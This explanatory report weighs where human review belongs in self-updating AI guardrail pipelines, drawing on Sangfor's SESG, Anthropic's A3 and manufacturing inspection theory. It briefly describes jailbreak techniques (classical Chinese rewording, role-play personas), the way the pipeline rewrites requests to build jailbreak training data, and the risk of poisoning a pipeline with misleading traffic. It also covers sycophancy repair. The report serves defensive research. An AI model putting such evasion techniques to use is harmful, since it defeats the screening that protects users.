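# Where to place human review in automated AI safety pipelines

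## What a self-updating safety pipeline is and where people stand in it

A self-updating safety pipeline is a sequence of programs that repairs an AI safety model after it has failed in use. The programs detect the failure, generate training data to correct it, check the data, retrain the model and release the new version. Each stage uses the previous stage's output. A round is one full pass through the pipeline, which ends either in an updated model or in a handover to people. Developers build these pipelines for speed, because new ways to get around a safety model appear within days, and a team that labels training examples by hand can take several days to respond to one.

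People still take part, but they see little of the work. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has run such a pipeline in production since April 2026, and its staff spend about two hours on each round, which takes 16 to 24 hours. When most stages run unattended and reviewers have only a few hours per round, someone has to decide which stages they should see. They could review the material that starts the round, the generated data, the retrained model just before release, or some mixture of these. A common choice is to review the end of the round, on the assumption that early mistakes are easy to fix.

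Where to place human review depends on what each stage does and what it passes to the next. Here, a checkpoint is a point where a person examines the work before the pipeline continues. Upstream means earlier in the sequence of stages, and downstream means later.

### Guardrails, fine-tuning and the F1 score

The model under repair is often a guardrail, a separate model that screens the requests another AI system receives and the answers it gives, and blocks harmful ones. For example, a bank might put a guardrail in front of its customer chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud before they reach the chatbot. People who want that help anyway look for a jailbreak, a wording that gets a harmful request past the defenses. In one jailbreak that Sangfor encountered in the spring of 2026, users rewrote their requests in classical Chinese.

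Developers correct a guardrail by fine-tuning. They take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a label that states the verdict the guardrail should give. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its verdicts match the labels. Fine-tuning cannot detect wrong labels, so mislabeled examples influence the guardrail as strongly as correct ones and push it toward wrong verdicts.

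A guardrail makes a false negative when it lets a harmful request through and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Counting only the first kind of mistake would give a perfect score to a guardrail that blocked everything, so developers usually report a measure that reflects both. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocked. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, usually on a scale of 0 to 100:

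F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful requests blocked, FP the number of harmless requests blocked, and FN the number of harmful requests let through. For example, Sangfor's test set for gambling promotion has 357 harmful and 399 harmless requests. Based on the company's rates, the guardrail it had in service at the end of March 2026 blocked 152 harmful requests, missed 205 and blocked 71 harmless ones by mistake, for a precision of 68%, a recall of 43% and an F1 of 52.4. After the update for this threat, the guardrail blocked 353 of the harmful requests and six of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 98.6.

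The formula leaves out the harmless requests that a guardrail correctly lets through, so it can give a high score to a guardrail that blocks too much. On Sangfor's test set for role-play jailbreaks, where users ask a chatbot to adopt a persona, the March guardrail blocked 97% of the harmful requests and two thirds of the harmless ones. It still scored 84 because the set has about twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones.

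### A round at Sangfor, stage by stage

Sangfor published a description of its pipeline, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), in August 2026. Each round has five stages, with a repair stage that runs only when the release test shows it is needed. Software agents (language models working under fixed instructions) do nearly all of the work after the first stage.

| Stage | Who or what does the work | Approximate time |
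|---|---|---|
| Threat definition | Security staff confirm the failure and assemble the evidence | 2 hours |
| Data generation | An agent writes about 4,000 samples | 5 hours |
| Data validation | An agent checks the labels and selects samples | 3 hours |
| Training | Software fine-tunes the model on eight graphics processors | 6 hours |
| Release test | An agent applies score thresholds | No separate figure |
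| Repair, if needed | Software runs a second kind of training | 8 hours |

Before a round begins, monitoring software searches live traffic for harmful requests that the guardrail missed. Some are jailbreaks in an unfamiliar form. Others are undisguised but get through because the training data lacked that kind of content. Sangfor's blue team, its defensive security staff, then decides whether the finding is a real threat. If so, the team prepares a threat definition, which explains how the threat works, where its boundary lies and what counts as a successful attack, and includes at least 30 examples from production traffic.

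The boundary clause largely determines which requests count. For gambling, it includes requests that coach people in betting or cheating or encourage them to gamble, but excludes an analysis of gambling for regulators, even if the vocabulary is similar. For the classical Chinese jailbreak, it excludes modern sentences with a few archaic words.

The generation agent turns this definition into training data made up of harmful samples and harmless ones that resemble them. It draws on a stock of more than 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests and as many harmless ones, which the blue team labeled earlier. In the classical Chinese round, the agent rewrote requests from this stock. One step put a sentence into the classical register, another replaced explicit terms with allusions, and a third varied the style. The agent added literary or academic framing sparingly, because too much can weaken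 the harmful intent. It discards a rewritten sample if a reader could reasonably take it for harmless talk about history or literature, because the label "harmful" would then be wrong.

The first of several validation layers checks labels. Sangfor's engineers found that a general question such as "is this harmful?" works badly. A betting guide and a warning against betting use nearly the same words, so a judge given only that question usually gives both the same verdict. The validation agent instead converts the blue team's boundary into two sets of judging rules. It uses one set to find innocent passages among samples labelled harmful, and the other to find disguised harm among samples labelled harmless. The agent keeps these rules for as long as the threat is in the pipeline, including when it checks a regenerated batch. The generator and validator therefore both work from what the blue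 team wrote in its two hours.

A further check examines how the whole batch covers Sangfor's ten categories of harm. The last layer runs each surviving sample through the current guardrail eight times. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail errs at least once or its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The agent keeps all the hard samples but only some of the easy ones, taking proportionally more of the easy ones from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles better.

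Hard samples cluster on the side where the guardrail fails, so a training set made only of them is lopsided. In the gambling round, training on hard samples alone produced an F1 of 90.1 and blocked almost 9% of harmless requests, while training on a mixture of hard and easier samples produced an F1 of 98.6 and blocked 1.5%. Across the six rounds that Sangfor reports in detail, training used between 50% and 70% of the generated samples.

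SESG then trains a new guardrail from the base model instead of adjusting the one in service. The base model is an openly available language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and SESG fine-tunes it on the data retained from every round so far. This keeps older threats in the training set, so the new version can still detect them. If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can revert to the earlier model.

The release test compares the retrained guardrail with fixed thresholds and has three possible outcomes:

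- The new version deploys if its F1 on the new threat is 95 or more and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points against the version in service.
- The round goes back to data generation if F1 on the new threat is below 90.
- In all other cases the guardrail goes through the repair stage and takes the same test again.

Repair uses reinforcement learning. The guardrail gives eight answers to each request, and a fixed formula rewards correct answers and penalizes missed harm more heavily than a wrongful block. Two of the six rounds needed repair, which raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7 in the classical Chinese round and from 93.5 to 98.4 in the role-play round. If the guardrail fails on a threat a second time, the threat leaves the automatic process and goes to the blue team.

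How strict a bar of 95 is depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test set. Sangfor's role-play set has 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless requests. On a set like this, a guardrail that caught every harmful request could wrongly block 132 harmless ones, about a fifth of them, and still pass. On the evidence Sangfor gives, none of the six released versions came near that rate, and the role-play version blocked under 2% of harmless requests.

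### What the pipeline achieved

Each of the six detailed rounds ended with the guardrail scoring above the threshold on the threat that had triggered the round. F1 rose most for false claims about which country a territory belongs to, from 21.6 to 99.0. To test whether the guardrail had learned more than the surface features of its own traffic, Sangfor also tried it on three published jailbreak methods that the pipeline had never trained on. The final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on these, compared with 71.5 to 82.2 for the March version. Over the six rounds, scores on five of six public benchmarks for general screening rose slightly, and the other fell by a quarter of a point.

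Some of these figures rest on more data than others. The test set for territorial claims has more than 3,800 requests. The set for dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, has only 184, so a score of 99.2 there means about two mistakes.

SESG is much faster than the old method, in which the blue team annotated a batch by hand, trained, inspected the failures and tried again. One threat took 40 to 90 hours that way, and the team could handle at most three or four a month. From April to June 2026 Sangfor faced 15 threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that generate the data are weak in such languages, so the batch was poor, and after two failures the case went to the blue team.

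### Where Sangfor's staff act

In this design, people only give the confirmation that opens each round and handle the cases the pipeline has failed to close. At two hours each, 15 confirmations take about 30 hours of human work over two months. Nobody routinely reads the 4,000 samples, and the pipeline uses arithmetic to choose between deployment, repair and regeneration.

Sangfor could have automated the first step too, since the monitoring software already finds the candidates. Its engineers say they keep a person there to keep the threat definition clean and make the pipeline hard to poison. An outsider could try to poison it by sending misleading traffic, such as harmless requests made to look like a new attack. Without a person at the start, the pipeline could generate thousands of samples from that traffic and train the next guardrail on them.

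Sangfor's comparison with AdaptiveGuard, a rival self-updating system, shows that an update round depends heavily on its first step, even without an attacker. AdaptiveGuard starts to adapt when a detector finds a request that looks unlike normal traffic. Territorial misinformation and bad safety advice look ordinary, so the detector flagged neither, no update followed, and F1 on the territorial threat remained at 18.8. A better training stage or a confirmation step would not have helped, because the threat never reached those stages. Human review at the start of a round can catch a false lead, but reviewers can only examine what monitoring has flagged.

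People may influence SESG at more than these two points. Sangfor says its pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and "clear release review," but it does not describe that review. Staff may examine each new version before customers get it, or the phrase may refer to a routine step with little bearing on safety. If a person does examine the model then, SESG has a third checkpoint, at the very end. The blue team's judgment also enters through the labeled requests behind the generated data and some of the harmless cases in the test sets, which it prepared outside the two hours.

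Other developers have placed people differently. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes developers or security analysts periodically reviewing the requests that the guardrail misjudged. They work out whether each one reflects a new attack, a change in the product or an unforeseen legitimate use, and this feedback guides changes to the guardrail's boundaries. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a guardrail that searches for new jailbreak research on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and updates its stored knowledge without human involvement.

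Larger companies run related loops on their main models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one for the AI agent in the company's web browser. When an automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and releases the updated agent to users. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has used automated attackers in training each successive production model since GPT-5.3.

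### A3, which starts from a single example

Sangfor's blue team gives its pipeline a written boundary and 30 or more examples. A3, short for Automated Alignment Agent, starts with only one example of the bad behavior (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026). That example can come from a person or from auditing software that looks for such failures. A3 came out of Anthropic's fellowship program in March 2026. It fine-tunes the language model that misbehaved, whereas SESG retrains a separate guardrail.

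Agents do the rest. The model describes what went wrong in the example and forms a hypothesis about the kind of request that triggers it. The data generation agent then proposes variations, each at most two changes away from an earlier hypothesis, taking into account how often the previous ones produced the failure. For every hypothesis, it writes 20 requests meant to trigger the bad behavior and 20 harmless counterparts. Ten iterations with five or six hypotheses each yield roughly 2,000 to 2,400 requests.

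Next, an agent divides the hypotheses among training, validation and a final test, reserving those that differ most from the training material for the final test. A fine-tuning agent tries different settings over about 30 training runs, including how much ordinary training data to mix in so that the model keeps its general abilities. All the agents share a log of the results of earlier attempts.

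Zhang and colleagues set two limits. The model should show the bad behavior on fewer than 5% of the requests designed to provoke it, and its accuracy on general capability tests should fall by no more than 1%. The agent tries to minimize false positives within those limits. The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model, and covered three failures, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

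On A3's own final test for sycophancy, the failure rate fell to 5.3%, with 1.1% false positives, which left the model just above the target. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. General ability barely changed, with one capability test dropping by half a point and another rising by two. The two sycophancy tests use different questions, so their failure rates are not directly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only the pipeline's own test would conclude that the problem was nearly gone and miss the 42% failure rate on the outside benchmark.

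The method's results also depended on the model being repaired. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, another small open model, lost its general abilities much more easily during fine-tuning, so the agent made ordinary data 85% of the training mix. That left little room for repair data, and sycophancy fell by only a little over 2 points.

People give A3 slightly more than "one example." In the released code, safety-research's *A3*, the operator also fills in a configuration file with a description of the safety problem, instructions for the model that judges the answers, and instructions for generating the desired behavior. These texts partly define the threat. Sangfor's staff write down how far the threat extends, whereas A3's agents explore its extent by trial, starting from the example. A3 has no built-in step that requires human approval after the operator fills in the configuration file.

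### Automating a process and automating research

SESG and A3 both follow steps that people designed in advance. Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, called this pipeline automation and distinguished it from research automation, in which AI systems take over the research itself, including choosing which ideas to test. In April 2025, he thought many safety pipelines were ready to be automated immediately, but he was much more skeptical that the AI of the time could manage research.

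Research automation has advanced since then. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) describe A3 as working "within a predefined pipeline" and contrast it with their own experiment, in which a general coding agent spent 12 hours devising ways to make another model safer. In a larger study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, people chose the benchmarks and the agents chose their own training methods.

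A designed pipeline offers more fixed places for reviewers than an agent that decides its own next step. Its stages run in the same order every round, so a team can put a checkpoint after data validation, record what it catches and compare it with a checkpoint somewhere else. In the most advanced form of pipeline automation that Hobbhahn foresaw, agents do even the narrow conceptual work while humans steer the process and verify the results. At Sangfor, humans still steer the process, but verification relies on a score of 95, apart from whatever happens in the release review.

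## What an error costs, and the argument that early errors are cheap

A team with only a few hours of review time per round should spend them where errors cost the most. The cost of an error at a stage is the probability that the stage produces it, multiplied by the damage to expect when it does. If a later check catches the error, the damage is rework: someone has to repair the mistake and repeat the work it spoiled. An error that passes every check and reaches the released system is an escaped error, and it causes the full loss. In symbols:

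C = p × [(1 − e) × R + e × L]

Here p is the probability of the error in one round, e is the probability that the error escapes once it occurs, R is the cost of rework, and L is the loss from an escape.

### Severity, likelihood, escape and reversibility

The formula separates four quantities that people often conflate when they call a stage "risky." Severity (S) is the damage an error would do in the released system if nobody corrected it. Likelihood is p, and the chance of escape is e. Reversibility (u) is the share of the damage that a later correction prevents or undoes. The loss is L = S × (1 − u).

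An error can be harder to reverse than it seems, because restoring a system does not undo its effects on everything else. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, keeps the previous model ready for a rollback. But planners may already have used the newer model's forecasts, so the operator also has to publish a correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, lists external impact as a separate category for the same reason.

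An example shows why the four need separate estimates. Suppose a pipeline like Sangfor's can make two errors. In the first, a fault in training produces a guardrail that lets nearly everything through. In the second, a badly worded sentence in the threat definition classifies one kind of betting advice as harmless. The figures below are invented and give labor, delay and damage in hours.

| | Training fault | Badly worded boundary |
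|---|---|---|
| Likelihood per round (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Rework if a check catches it (R) | 6 hours | 16 hours |
| Chance of escape (e) | 1% | 50% |
| Severity if never corrected (S) | 10,000 hours | 400 hours |
| Share a later correction undoes (u) | 50% | 25% |
| Loss from an escape (L) | 5,000 hours | 300 hours |
| Expected cost per round (C) | 1.1 hours | 15.8 hours |

One escaped training fault does almost 17 times as much damage as one escaped boundary error. But boundary errors do about 14 times as much damage per round, because they happen more often and are much harder to detect. Even if checks caught 95% of them, boundary errors would still account for 3 lost hours per round, nearly three times as many as training faults.

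Guidance on when AI agents need human approval relies mainly on the severity and reversibility of their actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends approval for high-stakes actions and, separately, for irreversible ones. It also lists atypical behavior and limits set by users as reasons for approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk actions while keeping the operator informed, but they need approval for anything high-risk or irreversible.

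These rules suit an agent that deletes files or makes payments. In a pipeline, they tend to place human review at the release step. Writing a threat definition looks harmless and anyone can edit the text later, so it probably wouldn't require approval. Neither set of rules has a separate criterion for how likely a mistake is to go unnoticed.

### The argument for guarding only the end

A stronger position is that a team can leave the early stages to software altogether. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

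1. Early outputs are drafts, which the team can discard and replace for little.
2. An early error does not grow as it moves through the later stages.
3. A later check will see it.
4. If a bad version is released anyway, the team can undo the release.

If all four are true, scarce reviewers are best placed at release, where they can catch errors from every stage, including late errors that nobody upstream could have seen. Reviewers placed upstream would spend their time on errors that would have done little harm and come to light anyway.

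This argument is best read as a design assumption, since developers tend to state parts of it and rely on the rest without stating it. IMDA's framework includes a case study from the accounting firm PwC in which staff treat early output as a first draft. Three agents at PwC Singapore write sections of internal reports, and staff must check the text before anyone relies on it. Sangfor's engineers apply a similar idea to whole rounds. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that they can discard a bad round by reverting, "with no residue carried forward."

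Other developers rely on the later check. Chen and colleagues called their automated research comparatively safe because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) grants that in most fields later experiments often expose mistakes that earlier ones missed, but says automated alignment research may be an exception. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) offers a procedure for undoing releases of models whose input data change over time. A retrained model has to beat the old one by a set margin of evidence. If the comparison is unclear, the operator goes back to the old model, a choice the paper calls "the cheap, safe default."

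*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIFT, a self-retraining document classifier from the software company FlowX.AI. Its design illustrates nearly the whole argument. A cheap model sorts most pages, and a language model labels the uncertain ones. Those labels then become training data for the cheap model. A retrained version can go live without human approval if its F1 does not drop on the classes the customer has marked as critical and it does no worse on a fixed set of examples that is never used for training. Otherwise, it needs human approval.

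Răduță and colleagues write that this gate "earns the autonomy." To test whether it would reject a bad version, they gave wrong labels to 60% of the training documents in one critical class. F1 on that class fell from 0.609 to 0.345, and the gate blocked the version. Corruption on that scale is hard to miss, so the test gives little evidence about whether the gate would catch subtler labeling errors. SIFT does not depend on the final gate alone, because it also has a queue in which people correct the judge's least confident labels.

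Google has placed human review at the end of the pipeline for CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws in software. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in October that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to an outside project. Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that software now finds and diagnoses the flaw, then writes and tests a patch, before Google engineers review the result. Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure for the beta phase.

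Neither of Google's posts claims that early errors do little harm. A patch is also well suited to review at the end, because an engineer can usually read the whole change, and the crash that prompted it provides a definite test. Nobody can read the 1.7 billion parameters of a retrained guardrail, so a reviewer at release has to judge it by its scores and a sample of its verdicts.

### The opposite rule from software engineering

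Software engineers have long taught that a defect costs more to fix the later someone finds it, which seems to contradict the argument that early errors are cheap. The best-known version of this rule comes from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which plots the relative cost of a fix against the project phase in which developers made it, using data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, and less steeply on small ones.

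The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. Changing one sentence in a requirements document can force changes in hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation. Similarly, thousands of training samples in a safety pipeline depend on the few sentences that define a threat.

Boehm later qualified the rule. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" on purpose. For small, noncritical systems, the ratio was closer to 5 to 1. Good architecture could lower the ratio even in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

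The largest test of the rule found almost no effect. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged about 47,000 defects, recording when each one arose, when they removed it and how long they spent diagnosing it, repairing it and checking the repair. The paper grouped the defects by the phase in which they arose and compared early fixes with late ones.

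Defects introduced before development began took a median of 10 minutes to resolve at design inspection and 11 minutes in system testing, several phases later. Requirements defects took a median of 13 minutes at the requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. Some requirements defects took much longer, with the 90th percentile rising from 42 minutes at the first review to 126 in system testing. But no group showed more than a threefold rise, and the only statistically significant increase was for planning defects, from a median of 8 minutes at the first review to 24 in unit testing.

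Menzies and colleagues also followed the rule's citations and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related work. In one published table of nine supporting estimates, only one came from real project data and four were fictitious examples. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, says in TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) that the evidence behind the curve does not meet any reasonable standard of research. According to a summary on Slashdot, he traced a popular chart of a hundredfold increase, credited to IBM, to course notes from an internal training program and found no data behind it.

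It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021) is by a teacher who gave up Boehm's curve because of the 2016 results, after teaching it for more than twenty years. A milder version of the curve may still be true. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* covers 7,000 defects from a single project, where the time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. On that curve, a defect found four phases after the mistake takes twice as long to fix as one found a phase after it.

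This evidence supports the argument for placing human review at the end of the pipeline, because it suggests that late repairs often take only slightly more work than early ones. However, the data that Menzies and colleagues used in their 2016 study stop before delivery, so they measure rework but not the loss from escaped errors. The study also does not directly test Boehm and Basili's hundredfold figure, which concerns problems found after delivery.

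The projects also checked for errors well before the end. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method developed at the institute that employed two of the study's four authors. Developers reviewed their own work with checklists and then inspected one another's, and they removed 44% of the defects before coding began. Late repairs may have taken little effort partly because these early reviews had already removed the errors that would have spread furthest. The study cannot show how much effort late repairs would take for a team that skipped those reviews. Most of the projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months.

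### Early checks on training data

Labeling training data resembles a safety pipeline more closely than software development does. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* (Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking labels early. In the workflow it considers, a program proposes labels, a human annotator corrects them and a second person reviews the result. An extra check can go before the annotator starts, between annotation and review, or after review.

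Their model starts with the share of machine labels that are wrong, E. The annotator and the reviewer each notice a certain fraction of these errors, their detection rates d_ann and d_rev. Without an extra check, the share of errors left at the end is:

E_final = E × (1 − d_ann) × (1 − d_rev)

An extra check with detection rate d multiplies the number of remaining errors by (1 − d). Because the order of multiplication does not matter, the check's position affects the final number of errors only if its detection rate varies by position.

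The timing of a check does affect how much human time errors take up. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 machine labels are wrong, and that annotators catch 60% of the errors that reach them, reviewers 50% and an extra check 70%. Without the extra check, 300 errors remain. With it, 90 remain wherever it is placed. But a check before annotation flags 1,050 errors before anyone has worked on them, while a check after review flags 210 that an annotator and a reviewer have already spent time on.

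False alarms reduce the saving. If the early check also rejected 5% of the 8,500 correct labels, it would send 425 of them back for unnecessary work. Kothari and colleagues accept that an imprecise early check can raise costs overall.

The model also favors early checks because it tracks only errors in the machine's labels, a limitation the paper does not discuss. Annotators and reviewers make mistakes too, and a check that runs before they start cannot catch those. Some useful checks need finished work. For example, a team can measure whether two annotators agree only after both have labeled the same item.

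The paper cites Boehm and later software studies, with cost ratios between 4 and 100, as evidence that late detection is expensive. It does not cite the 2016 study that failed to find the effect. Its own comparison of layouts gives relative costs of 1.0 for a check before annotation, 1.2 for one after annotation and 1.3 for one after review, but these figures come from the team's experience and are only illustrative. Kothari and colleagues say they have run no controlled experiment, and they largely accept the objection that the evidence is insufficient. They also surveyed 47 papers on annotation quality and found that only two stated when the checks took place.

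They also discuss the objection that labeling errors usually stay local, while software bugs can spread unpredictably. This matches the second premise of the argument for guarding the end. They reply that labeling errors probably do compound, but that nobody has shown it. The best data in the paper come from a 2024 study by Rädsch and colleagues, which covered 57,648 images and 924 annotators. Better labeling instructions improved the results more than additional quality checks did. The threat definition plays the role of those instructions in a safety pipeline, so the finding is a reason to put human effort into it, although the finding does not compare early checks with late ones.

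### When an early error is cheap and when it is expensive

Boehm's rule and the idea that early drafts take little work to redo can both be right, because rework depends on where an error starts and where someone finds it. The stage times that Ming and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of the rework caused by an error in the threat definition, assuming the team recognizes the cause at once and repeats every stage up to the one where it found the error.

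| When someone finds the error | Work to repeat | Rework |
|---|---|---|
| Before data generation | Threat definition | 2 hours |
| After data generation | Definition and generation | 7 hours |
| After data validation | Definition, generation and validation | 10 hours |
| At the release test | All of these and training | 16 hours |

The same mistake takes eight times as long to correct at the release test as before data generation. This is far below Boehm's hundredfold increase but larger than anything in the 2016 software data. Software developers can often change one part of a program and keep the rest, but when a threat definition is wrong, Sangfor has to replace most of what came from it, including the validation agent's judging rules.

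When an error affects only a single sample, early outputs are drafts that are easy to replace. If a sample fails the label check, the generation agent repairs it and keeps the rest of the batch.

Even the 16 hours may not cost much money, because only two of them are staff time. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for the language model behind each of their research agents and $150 an hour for human researchers. At those rates, eight hours of generation and validation would cost $32 and two hours of staff time would cost $300. Six hours on eight graphics processors would be an additional cost. This is the best support for the first premise, that work done by software is cheap to throw away.

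Delay is the larger harm from rework, because the old guardrail stays in service and keeps missing the new threat until the round succeeds. The delay can exceed 16 hours, because a low score at the release test does not show which stage caused it. When F1 is below 90, the pipeline returns to data generation and reuses the same threat definition. If the definition is at fault, generation, validation and training take another 14 hours before the case reaches the blue team, and the error adds about 30 hours in total.

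An early error is easy to fix if someone finds it early. A team whose only reviewers are at release has no one to do that, so any early error its automated checks miss will be harder to fix by the time it is found. The argument for reviewing only at release does not account for this difference.

Even so, rework alone is a weak reason for Sangfor to add a second reader for its threat definitions. If one definition in ten contains a serious error, a reader who caught every error would prevent 14 to 28 hours of delay in one round out of ten, an average of 1.4 to 2.8 hours per round. The reading would take staff time, and most of the time saved would be machine time.

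Errors that escape the later checks can change that calculation. In the invented example of the badly worded boundary, rework accounts for only 0.8 of the 15.8 hours of expected loss per round, and escaped errors account for the other 15. Making drafts easy to redo reduces only the rework, so whether a team can safely leave its early stages unreviewed depends mostly on how many early errors escape.

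## How manufacturers decide where to inspect

How many early errors go undetected depends on where the checks are, and manufacturers have studied where to put them mathematically since the 1960s. In the inspection allocation problem, a part passes through a fixed series of stages, such as drilling, plating and assembly, and each stage may damage it. An inspector after a stage can find the damage, but inspection costs money, and so does further work on a part that is already defective. The manufacturer wants the set of inspection points with the lowest total cost.

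*Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) reviews about 60 papers on the problem and divides it into two questions: how many inspection stations a line should have, and where a fixed number of stations should go. A safety team with a few hours of review time per round mostly faces the second question.

### Deming's rule for a single stage

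The simplest version has only one place to inspect. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work with Japanese manufacturers, derived a rule for it. Let p be the share of parts that arrive defective, k the cost of inspecting one part, and r the cost of repairing or replacing a defective one. A defective part that continues down the line causes an additional cost, A, because workers later have to take the product apart, fix it and test it again. The average cost per part is then:

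Inspect every part: k + p × r

Inspect no parts: p × (r + A)

The term p × r appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Inspection is cheaper when p × A is greater than k, or:

p > k / A

Suppose it costs $1 to inspect a part and $50 to deal with a defective one inside a finished machine. Inspection breaks even when 2% of parts are defective, so the manufacturer should inspect every part if the rate is higher and none if it is lower. At 5%, each $1 inspection saves an average of $2.50 in later costs, compared with only 50 cents at 1%.

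Inspecting only some of the parts never costs less than the cheaper of these two options. If the manufacturer inspects a random share f of the parts, the average cost apart from repairs is f × k + (1 − f) × p × A. This is a straight line in f, so it is lowest when f is 0 or 1.

Sampling can still help when the defect rate varies from batch to batch, because a sample may reveal a bad batch. But if every part has the same independent chance of being defective, finding ten sound parts in a batch doesn't make the remaining parts more likely to be sound.

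The inspection specialist Emmanuel Papadakis compared the rule with several examples from manufacturing. Full inspection had saved money in the cases where the rule called for it. Deming aimed to improve the process until inspection could stop, but in several of the examples full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Papadakis also identified a critical assumption, which is that the manufacturer continuously monitors the process with control charts, which show when a measurement leaves its normal range. The manufacturer must also keep anything made while a measurement is out of range away from the inspection station.

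### From one stage to a whole line

On a line with several stages, the cost of letting a defect through depends on the other inspections. The manufacturer pays for a little extra work if the next inspector catches the defect, and for a failure in the customer's hands if nobody does. The manufacturer therefore has to choose all the inspection points together. A line with three possible points has eight possible layouts, and a line with 20 has more than a million.

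Deming's all-or-nothing rule for a single stage extends to a whole production line. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) considered both where to inspect and what share of parts to inspect at each location. They proved that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest when each location inspects either every part or none. In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, White (1966) found that, under certain conditions, the best plan for lines where inspectors replace the defective items they find is also to inspect either the whole batch or nothing at each stage.

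These results rule out all partial inspections, but many layouts remain. Lindsay and Bishop searched them by dynamic programming, a method that solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. It works well here if inspectors are perfect. Every part that leaves a perfect inspection is sound, so nothing before the inspection affects later costs, and the cost of the line between two inspections depends only on where those inspections are.

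Let c(m, n) be the cost of inspecting after stage n when the previous inspection came after stage m. It includes the inspection itself and the repair of every defect that arose between the two. Let V(n) be the lowest possible cost of everything up to and including an inspection after stage n. Starting from V(0) = 0, the planner works forward along the line:

V(n) = the smallest value of V(m) + c(m, n) over all earlier points m

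After the last stage, the planner adds to each plan's cost the loss from defects that arose after its last inspection, then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. This is the same calculation as finding the shortest route on a map, with inspection points as towns and costs as road lengths.

Trippi (1968) programmed a version of this calculation in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, a master's thesis that White supervised at MIT. For a line of 48 stages, the calculation needs the costs of 1,225 stretches, whereas trying every layout would require the costs of about 281 trillion layouts. MIT's IBM computer took just over two minutes.

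Trippi chose costs and defect rates that he considered typical of an assembly line with many small operations. Each stage ruined 2% of the parts and did repairable damage to another 5%. A defective product cost $20 if it left the factory.

| Inspections | Total quality cost per 1,000 parts |
|---|---|
| None | $19,386 |
| One, after the last stage | $4,548 |
| Two, in the best positions | $3,775 |
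| Four, in the best positions (the optimum) | $3,580 |
| Ten, spread roughly evenly | $3,740 |

A single inspection at the end achieved 94% of the best layout's saving. The three additional inspections reduced the remaining cost by about a fifth, mainly because they removed ruined parts before the line did more work on them. Their exact positions hardly mattered, since the four arrangements of six inspections that Trippi tried differed in cost by less than 0.1%. He also expected most real factories to need an inspection after the last stage.

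Early inspections became much more valuable when Trippi made each stage more expensive than the one before. The best layout then had 18 inspections and cost $4,551, while the best layout with only two cost $12,443. Both included a perfect inspection at the end, so the difference came from work the line wasted on ruined parts. A safety pipeline is closer to Trippi's first case if the wasted work is mostly inexpensive machine time, and to this one if each repeated stage leaves users exposed for longer.

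### Inspectors who make mistakes

Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, dropped the assumption that inspectors are perfect. In their model, a part that has passed inspection may still be defective, and the planner has to keep track of how likely that is. They found that the best policy at a stage is usually, but not always, to inspect only if the risk of a defect is above a single cutoff, as in Deming's rule.

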